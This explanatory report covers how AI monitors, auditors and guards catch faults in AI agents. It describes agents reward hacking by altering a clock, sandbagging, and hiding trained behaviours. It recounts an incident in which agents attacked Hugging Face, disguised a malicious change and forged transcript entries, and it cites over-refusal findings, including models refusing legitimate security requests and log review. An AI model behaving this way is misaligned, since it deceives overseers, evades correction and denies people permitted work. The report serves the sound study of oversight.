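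Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages had little effect on the monitors. This does not show that they could catch a model trying to hide its intentions. Many of the prompted examples were obvious, and METR warns that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a single transcript and suggests comparing a model's performance across tasks.

The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead altered the clock so that the scorer measured only a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini scored this transcript 0, with the explanation that the agent had made only valid improvements. Most monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves an operator few useful thresholds.

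Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests in October 2026 for *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging result is hardly better than METR's a year earlier, perhaps because some transcripts contain too little evidence for any reviewer to detect it.

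Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An organisation that relies on a model for this work should therefore check that the model will do it, and check again after each update.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not good enough where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a fault is. An operator who knows a reviewer's error rates can correct for them:

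share faulty = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 9% of transcripts. The operator can estimate that (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 5.3%, of the transcripts are faulty, without knowing which flags are correct. But this estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the false-positive rate on the operator's own transcripts were 7%, the estimate would be about 2.7%.

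Both studies used only general-purpose models as reviewers, so their results show what AI review can do but not whether a specialised reviewer would do better.

### Pooling small faults across tasks

Pooling cases across tasks, as described earlier, is part of what Kellogg and colleagues call **capability-based monitoring**. Older hospital models each do one job, and staff expect them to get worse as patients change, so it makes sense to monitor each job separately. A general-purpose model uses the same ability in many jobs, so Kellogg and colleagues would organise monitoring by abilities such as summarising, translating and extracting information.

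In their hypothetical hospital, long inputs cause omissions in all three tasks. Made-up figures show why pooling helps.

| Task | Omissions in long inputs | Omissions in short inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 2 of 20 | 2 of 180 |
| Consultation notes | 2 of 20 | 2 of 180 |
| Patient instructions | 2 of 20 | 2 of 180 |
| All three | 6 of 60 | 6 of 540 |

If length made no difference, two or more of a single task's four omissions would still fall among the long inputs about 5% of the time, so staff could reasonably dismiss that as chance. In the pooled figures, six or more omissions would fall there only about 1 time in 2,000. Staff who check many possible causes will still find some coincidences, so they should confirm a pattern by experiment.

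Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping a set of example inputs from every task so that staff can confirm that the tasks share a fault and check that the repair works for all of them, which it may not. LLM judges would do the frequent screening, and people would review what the judges flag and periodically check the judges. The hospital would also name someone responsible for finding the cause of a decline, since detecting one achieves little if nobody investigates it.

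Kellogg and colleagues propose this approach but report no trial of it. They accept that nobody has yet settled which abilities to track, and that the riskiest uses, such as recommending treatment without a clinician's review, still need their own monitoring. Pooling can also mislead if the tasks share a model but differ in their prompts or document search, because the fault may lie in those differences. However, many hospitals rent the same models, so a hospital that diagnoses a fault could warn the others.

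### Testing a suspected cause

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an investigating model to automate the step from hypothesis to experiment. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that produces random whole numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called the inputs "max" and "min", although "max" was not the highest number the function could return. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

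The system, called CHIVE, first collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation for the behaviour. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

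Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured results more than the explanations, many of which they expect to be incomplete or partly wrong. An edit may change several things at once, and a small change of wording can alter an unstable answer for no clear reason. Rare faults are also harder to test by editing and rerunning. If a model omits an allergy once in 1,000 summaries, 30 reruns will show no omission 97% of the time even if the cause is still there.

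A rerun is still better evidence of what caused a behaviour than the model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues applied CHIVE to models that reason in writing before answering, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning.

They also tested whether specialised tools that read a model's activations could identify causes without a rerun. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult one of three tools:

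- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features, each with a short description

None of the tools made the predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone, and replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The tools usually detected the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. The test did not cover methods that alter activations, because changing the model would be too similar to running the experiment.

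### Finding a fault that a model hides

A reviewer may have to find a fault without an incident to start from. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

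With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model wrote varied text openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. When the agent wrote the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none matched the best prompting tools. One that steered the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

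The 58% success rate depends heavily on how the models acquired their faults. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may not resemble either case.

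Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent then failed to use well. The agent underused some tools, failed to separate useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. A better diagnostic tool may therefore help little until the agent using it also improves.

People may be able to fill that gap. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an audit of three models built to sabotage their users' work. An automated agent exposed one of them by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to give a success rate, but in this audit the software was more useful for choosing what to read than for judging the models.

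### Diagnosing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

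OpenAI first reported that the agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. After reviewing the records, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be trying more to learn how the automated scorer worked. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the prescribed method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents also expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, which it was not set up to do. Guarding the solutions more carefully would not have fixed the impossible tasks or corrected the agents' expectations about the scorer.

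The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They could not read all of this themselves, so they used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The agents used about $400,000 in API credit, which OpenAI supplied, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their collection. They concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

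The investigators could also check some of the software's work against known answers. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so an analysis agent wrote a program that estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the real time. The investigators tested the program by hiding about 139,000 of these known times and having it estimate them. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

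Judgements about behaviour were harder to check. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how a question was phrased. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier, looser searches, which included some other kinds of tampering, found about 50%.

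The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that a second analysis agent then suggested the first had overstated the problem, partly on the grounds that the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the attackers' own message board.

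Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That finding comes from a sweep of the transcripts by analysis agents, which may have given too charitable a picture of deception, according to the full report. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it misled them deliberately.

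The records were not fully reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious ones, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and their automated search had missed some known cases.

The investigation also did not look into how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not rerun it. They therefore inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote and did, without experiments like those CHIVE performs. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, test the effect of removing parts of that data. METR expects such a full investigation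 to take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they noted it. They took no payment beyond the credit, but they say the wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

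### Testing AI investigators

Greenblatt half-jokingly called this work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so much on AI. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) measures how much of such an investigation models can do alone. Its benchmark uses logs from another incident, in which OpenAI agents left messages for one another on a German wiki. People had already published a report on the incident, and the benchmark's developers took from it 38 findings that a reader could reach from the logs. Models had up to two hours to work out what had happened and write a report of no more than 3,000 words.

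The findings covered counted for 70% of the score, and how well the summary conveyed the main story counted for 30%. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, at 51.5%, although most of its longer runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through because of a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes. Claude Fable 5.1, which served as the benchmark's grader, refused every request to investigate.

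A model can find the evidence and still score low because its report has to be short. The original report was probably three times as long as the limit allowed, and GPT-6 Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings when it could write 5,000 words. Choosing what matters is part of an investigation, though, and the analysis agents at OpenAI also often failed to highlight their most important findings.

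The benchmark is easier than a real investigation in one respect, because each model receives a fixed set of logs that the benchmark's developers know to be sufficient. Wijk and colleagues had to recognise that their first set of logs was incomplete, ask for more, and revise their account when the new logs arrived.

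## Why some errors remain however good the monitor

When a fault is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 1,000 are faulty. A monitor with a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, close to METR's best result for reward hacking, flags 850 of the faulty runs and 49,950 of the 999,000 faultless ones. Only 850 of its 50,800 flags are correct, a precision of 1.7%. Checking every flag, at one minute each, would take one person about 21 working weeks.

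In general,

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of runs that are faulty, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies this to the same million runs.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 850 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 85% | 1% | 850 | 9,990 | 7.8% |
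| 85% | 0.1% | 850 | 999 | 46% |
| 85% | 0.01% | 850 | 100 | 89% |

Catching every fault barely improves precision, because almost all the flags come from runs with no fault. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 46%, so more than half of the flags are still wrong.

The same error rates matter much less when the fault is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound ones. About 26% of the skills were vulnerable, so roughly 84% of its flags would be correct.

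Computer security has had this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for software that detects intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-positive rate has to be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Better pattern matching would not remove those alerts, because the detector would need information about the reason for the activity.

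False alarms can also lower the detection rate in practice. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that they overload staff and reduce trust, so people may ignore a real alarm.

### Counting faults with an imprecise monitor

A monitor whose flags are mostly wrong can still help estimate how common a fault is. Suppose people check a random 1,000 of the 50,800 flagged runs. They should find about 17 faulty ones, which suggests about 850 among all the flagged runs. Dividing by the 85% detection rate gives an estimate of 1,000 faulty runs in the million. Chance alone could put this estimate anywhere between about 550 and 1,500. But if people instead checked 1,000 runs chosen at random from the whole million, they would expect to find only one faulty run, and 37% of the time they would find none.

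The company still needs to know the detection rate, which it can't learn from flagged runs. It could plant known faults or have people check some runs the monitor passed.

Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the system is more likely to select items with high scores and many views. A language model then labels the selected items. To correct for the uneven selection, the system weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. Poor risk scores therefore make the estimate less precise but do not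 bias it.

Errors by the labelling model push the measured rate in one direction. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. When a measured rate jumps, the team therefore labels the same items again and sends those that most affect the rate to experts before accepting the rise. The system has run daily for over a year, but outsiders cannot check the absolute rates for sensitive policies because Pinterest keeps them confidential.

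The correction formula from the previous section needs no labels for the flagged runs, but when faults are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can make its result meaningless. In the million-run example, the monitor flags 5.08% of runs, so a company that measured the false-positive rate as 5.1% instead of 5% would get a negative estimate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where three of four corrected estimates for a set of film recommendations were negative because the false-positive rate was estimated from only three labelled examples.

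A very low flag rate can also mean that the monitor is missing faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that missed most faults in agents handling transactions and reported no faults in one test. The paper concludes that such a result gives no information about the true fault rate unless people also check some cases independently.

### The limit on perfect guards

Base rates make errors costly, but they leave open whether a better monitor could avoid errors altogether. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that for some rules no monitor can. Their argument uses these definitions:

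- A **generator** is a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and produces a string of text. It is full if it can produce every possible finite string.
- A **policy** is the set of all forbidden strings.
- A **guard** is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.
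- A policy is **decidable** if some algorithm can take any string and, after a finite number of steps, correctly answer whether it is forbidden.

Theorem 1 states that a full generator has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is simple, because an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard. The other direction takes three steps:

1. Suppose an exact guard exists, and someone wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden.
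2. They try prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the generator produces that string. The search always ends, because the generator can produce every string.
3. They give the prompt and the string to the guard, whose verdict is correct by assumption. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.

If the policy is undecidable, the guard also makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would make it exact, which the theorem rules out. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. The same limit applies to larger guards and to guards that are themselves language models.

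Whether this matters depends on how the rule defines a forbidden output.

| Forbidden output | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can compare the text with the list |
| A false statement of arithmetic | No | By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no program can list all the true statements |
| A program that would ever take a harmful action | No | The program may act only after a calculation that might never finish |
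| A program that would take a harmful action within 1,000 steps | Yes | A guard can run it in isolation for 1,000 steps |

To see why the third rule is undecidable, suppose an agent writes a script that performs a long calculation and then deletes the table patients_old. The script deletes the table only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. A guard that runs the script to find out may wait forever.

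A decidable rule can also be a bad substitute for what people want. A guard meant to keep summaries true could perfectly enforce a ban on the word "nifedipine", but it would block correct summaries for patients who take the drug and pass summaries that invent any other drug.

The result about truth is also limited in scope. It covers arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, but truth is decidable for arithmetic with addition alone. It does not show that claims about a patient's medicines are undecidable. A monitor gets those claims wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as an incomplete record. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead their reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who follows any encoded program exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They say this is not a theorem about persuading people.

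### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at some maximum length, so they are not full generators and the theorem does not apply to them directly. A length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if it is only a list of every forbidden output. That list could be impossibly long, because a model that chooses from 50,000 tokens can write about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. A particular policy might still have a short exact rule, but for an undecidable policy no single method can produce the right guard for every length limit.

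Amer and colleagues also stress that the theorem sets no lower bound on the average error, because infinitely many errors can all fall on strings that almost never occur. For any policy, any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, such as one in a billion outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that. The proof shows only that this guard exists, and there is no general recipe for building one when the policy is undecidable.

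A low average error gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the outputs that the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound for this case:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that a use comes from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. In a made-up example where 1 use in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, or $5 million over a million uses, even if the guard almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

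The paper is the first version of a preprint, dated November 2026, so other researchers may still find mistakes in it. The central result is fairly safe because it follows from long-established theorems by Turing, Gödel and Henry Rice, and the proof of Theorem 1 takes only a few lines. The policy recommendations depend on further arguments, which the paper keeps separate from the mathematics.

Limited computing power is a separate obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

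### Why checking actions can be easier than judging text

Theorem 2 in the preprint by Amer and colleagues covers an **execution monitor**, which watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. Here the policy is a set of forbidden action sequences. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given sequence is forbidden.

Many useful rules are easy to enforce without predicting what a program will do. Suppose the rule is that no program may delete a database table. A guard that reads the agent's script can't always tell whether the script will ever reach the delete command. An execution monitor doesn't have to, because it lets the script run and stops it if the next action is a deletion. If the script never reaches the delete command, the monitor never has to act. It therefore prevents every deletion and stops no program that obeys the rule.

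Preventing every harmful action requires a complete list of such actions, a monitor that observes every action, and the ability to stop each harmful one in time. A script that can reach the database through a connection the monitor can't observe breaks the second condition. The result is a mathematical argument for the permissions and sandboxes described earlier.

The advantage disappears if the harm lies in the content of an action. Sending an email is observable, but if the rule forbids emails with false statements, the monitor must judge the text before the email goes out, just as a guard must. Amer and colleagues note that some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and do their damage through what they write.

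Rules that depend on what the user wants still need judgement, as with the fixed controls described earlier. A company can sometimes avoid that judgement by blocking all deletions, but then the agent cannot do legitimate clean-up work.

### The cost of blocking permitted outputs

A guard that blocks every output is perfectly safe under the definition in Theorem 1, which requires only that nothing forbidden gets through. Amer and colleagues argue that developers can't treat such caution as harmless, because a blocked output may be a warning, a remedy or criticism that would reveal a flaw in the policy itself. They present these harms as possibilities and do not claim that a particular filter has caused them.

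Some evidence comes from cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three language models refused 12.2% of them on average. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none about reading logs.

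Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned authorisation, and removing those mentions lowered it to 13.7%. There is some reason to distrust such claims, because an attacker can type the same words. A company could instead verify a user's role through their account, where it would be harder to fake.

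The models in this test date from 2024, and the count of refusals includes vague answers that avoided practical details. The refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate guard, but separate guards can cause the same problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, because the benchmark's developers chose prompts that were likely to cause them.

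Some developers accept these errors deliberately. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew its classifiers would wrongly block many legitimate biology questions. It released Claude Fable 5 with them anyway, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the classifiers allowed people in other fields to use the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards, although this stopped soon afterwards.

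Whether such a trade is reasonable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the million-run example, blocking every flagged run would stop 850 faulty runs and 49,950 sound ones, or about 59 sound runs for each faulty one. That might be worthwhile if the fault could contribute to a biological weapon, but not if it were a wrong date on an invoice. The answer also depends on what happens after a run is flagged. Anthropic sends most blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model that can answer them, so many users with harmless questions get a weaker answer instead of none, though someone defending against a cyberattack may still lose valuable time.

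### What a policy can promise instead of "never"

A policy that promises a model will never state a falsehood or cause harm covers some outputs that no one can reliably identify as false or harmful. Amer and colleagues recommend that such a policy state a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use, the kind of attacker it accounts for, and who reviews the mistakes. Promising "never" is still reasonable for a banned phrase or for an action that a monitor can always observe and stop.

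Safety engineers already write requirements this way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat assurance as a justified limit on failures, such as no more than one in a million demands. They argue that testing alone cannot justify such a limit. A system would have to pass about three million independent tests without a failure to give 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million demands. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. They therefore favour surrounding an AI system with simpler guards that engineers can understand and verify.

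For the hospital assistant, the policy could replace "never invents a drug" with specific commitments. The numbers here are only examples:

- **Missed faults:** at most 1 in 10,000 summaries that reach a clinician contains a drug with no support in the patient's record.
- **False alarms:** the monitor holds back at most 1 in 50 sound summaries.
- **Conditions:** both limits apply to English-language summaries written from complete electronic records. Deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in an uploaded document, have their own test and limit.
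- **Review:** a pharmacist checks each held summary within an hour. A named safety officer has staff check a monthly sample of the summaries that passed, and can suspend the assistant.

A hospital needs both error limits, because it could meet either one alone by blocking every summary or passing them all. To support the first limit with 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 randomly chosen summaries that had passed the monitor, none containing an invented drug. A small hospital might take years to collect that many, so it may have to accept a looser limit or pool its results with other hospitals that use the same system.

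A named reviewer needs time to read the cases and authority to act on them. Amer and colleagues say that overseers also need enough information to question a decision, and that users need a way to challenge refusals as well as harmful outputs. If the pharmacist received 59 false alarms for each real one, the hospital would have to improve the monitor or hire more pharmacists before it could honestly promise a check within an hour.

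## When the overseer shares the faults of the system it oversees

When one monitor misses too many faults, developers often add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of all faults, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. When p is 10%, 1% of faults get past both monitors if ρ is 0, and 5.5% do if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing.

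Dividing the formula by p gives the share of one monitor's misses that the other also misses, p + ρ(1 − p). If each monitor misses 1 fault in 10 and the correlation is 0.5, this share is 55%. The second monitor would therefore miss more than half of the faults for which the operator needs a backup.

An operator can measure ρ by planting faults. Suppose each monitor misses 20 of 200 planted faults, and both miss 11 of the same faults. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, so ρ is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.5.

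These calculations assume that the operator acts when either monitor raises a flag, which also increases false alarms. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 5% of faultless cases, independently, would together flag almost 10% of them.

A monitor can also share faults with the model it checks. A judge that has learned the wrong protein variant for sotorasib, the drug in the earlier example, will approve an answer with the same mistake, even if neither model is deceptive. A predictor without goals, such as Scientist AI, would have no incentive to collude with an agent, but it could still make the same mistakes as the agent.

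### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to examine multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

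Using models from different companies reduced this agreement only slightly. On the leaderboard with 349 models, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead many models to the same choice.

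Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will agree often for that reason alone. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. With independent errors, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1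 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. These models are now old, but newer ones also share many errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a task much like a claim checker's. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people set the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

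k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For this panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a separate test of preference judgements. An operator without labelled cases would not know which judge was best, so a vote might still be a reasonable choice.

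A vote can also discard useful information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Sending the questions models disagree on to a person would use some of that information, but would require more reviews.

Copies of one model make poor backups for each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.24 between different models used as judges. The table is only a rough guide to what these correlations would mean for two monitors, because the studies counted all errors, not just missed faults.

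| Correlation | Basis | Faults past both if each misses 10% | Faults past both if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent monitors | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.24 | Different models, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 3.2% | 0.25% |
| 0.39 | Different models, in Kohli's panel | 4.5% | 0.40% |
| 0.68 | Copies of one model, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 7.1% | 0.68% |

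A second model from another family is still worth having, because at a correlation of 0.39 it would catch more than half of what the first one missed. But it protects much less than one would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

### Judges that resemble the model they grade

Earlier studies found that LLM judges favour their own answers, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the rankings. Goel and colleagues tested whether this solves the problem. They put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, and nine judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which Goel and colleagues used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

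Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because more accurate models get better marks and also resemble a capable judge more closely. After correcting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in marks. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

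Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, and some did so especially for models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. A weak judge of a strong model may therefore raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

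Both results could occur without the judge favouring familiar answers, since a judge that has learned the same falsehood will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation but did not establish its cause. Their judges also had to rely on their own knowledge. In Chung and colleagues' checker, the same model wrote and judged the summaries, but the effect could be smaller because a judge that compares a summary with a patient's record relies less on its own knowledge.

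### Monitors trained on a large model's labels

A small monitor trained on labels from a large model can learn the large model's mistakes. Claude models labelled the examples for CompanionGuard and for the probes that flag invented names, and three commercial models determined most of the labels in GuardZoo.

Testing a monitor on labels from the same source as its training labels hides the mistakes it has inherited from that source. Suppose a large model recognises 90 of 100 real faults and labels the other ten as faultless. A small monitor trained on those labels learns to flag 95% of the 90 and none of the ten. A test that uses the large model's labels would give a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate is about 86%.

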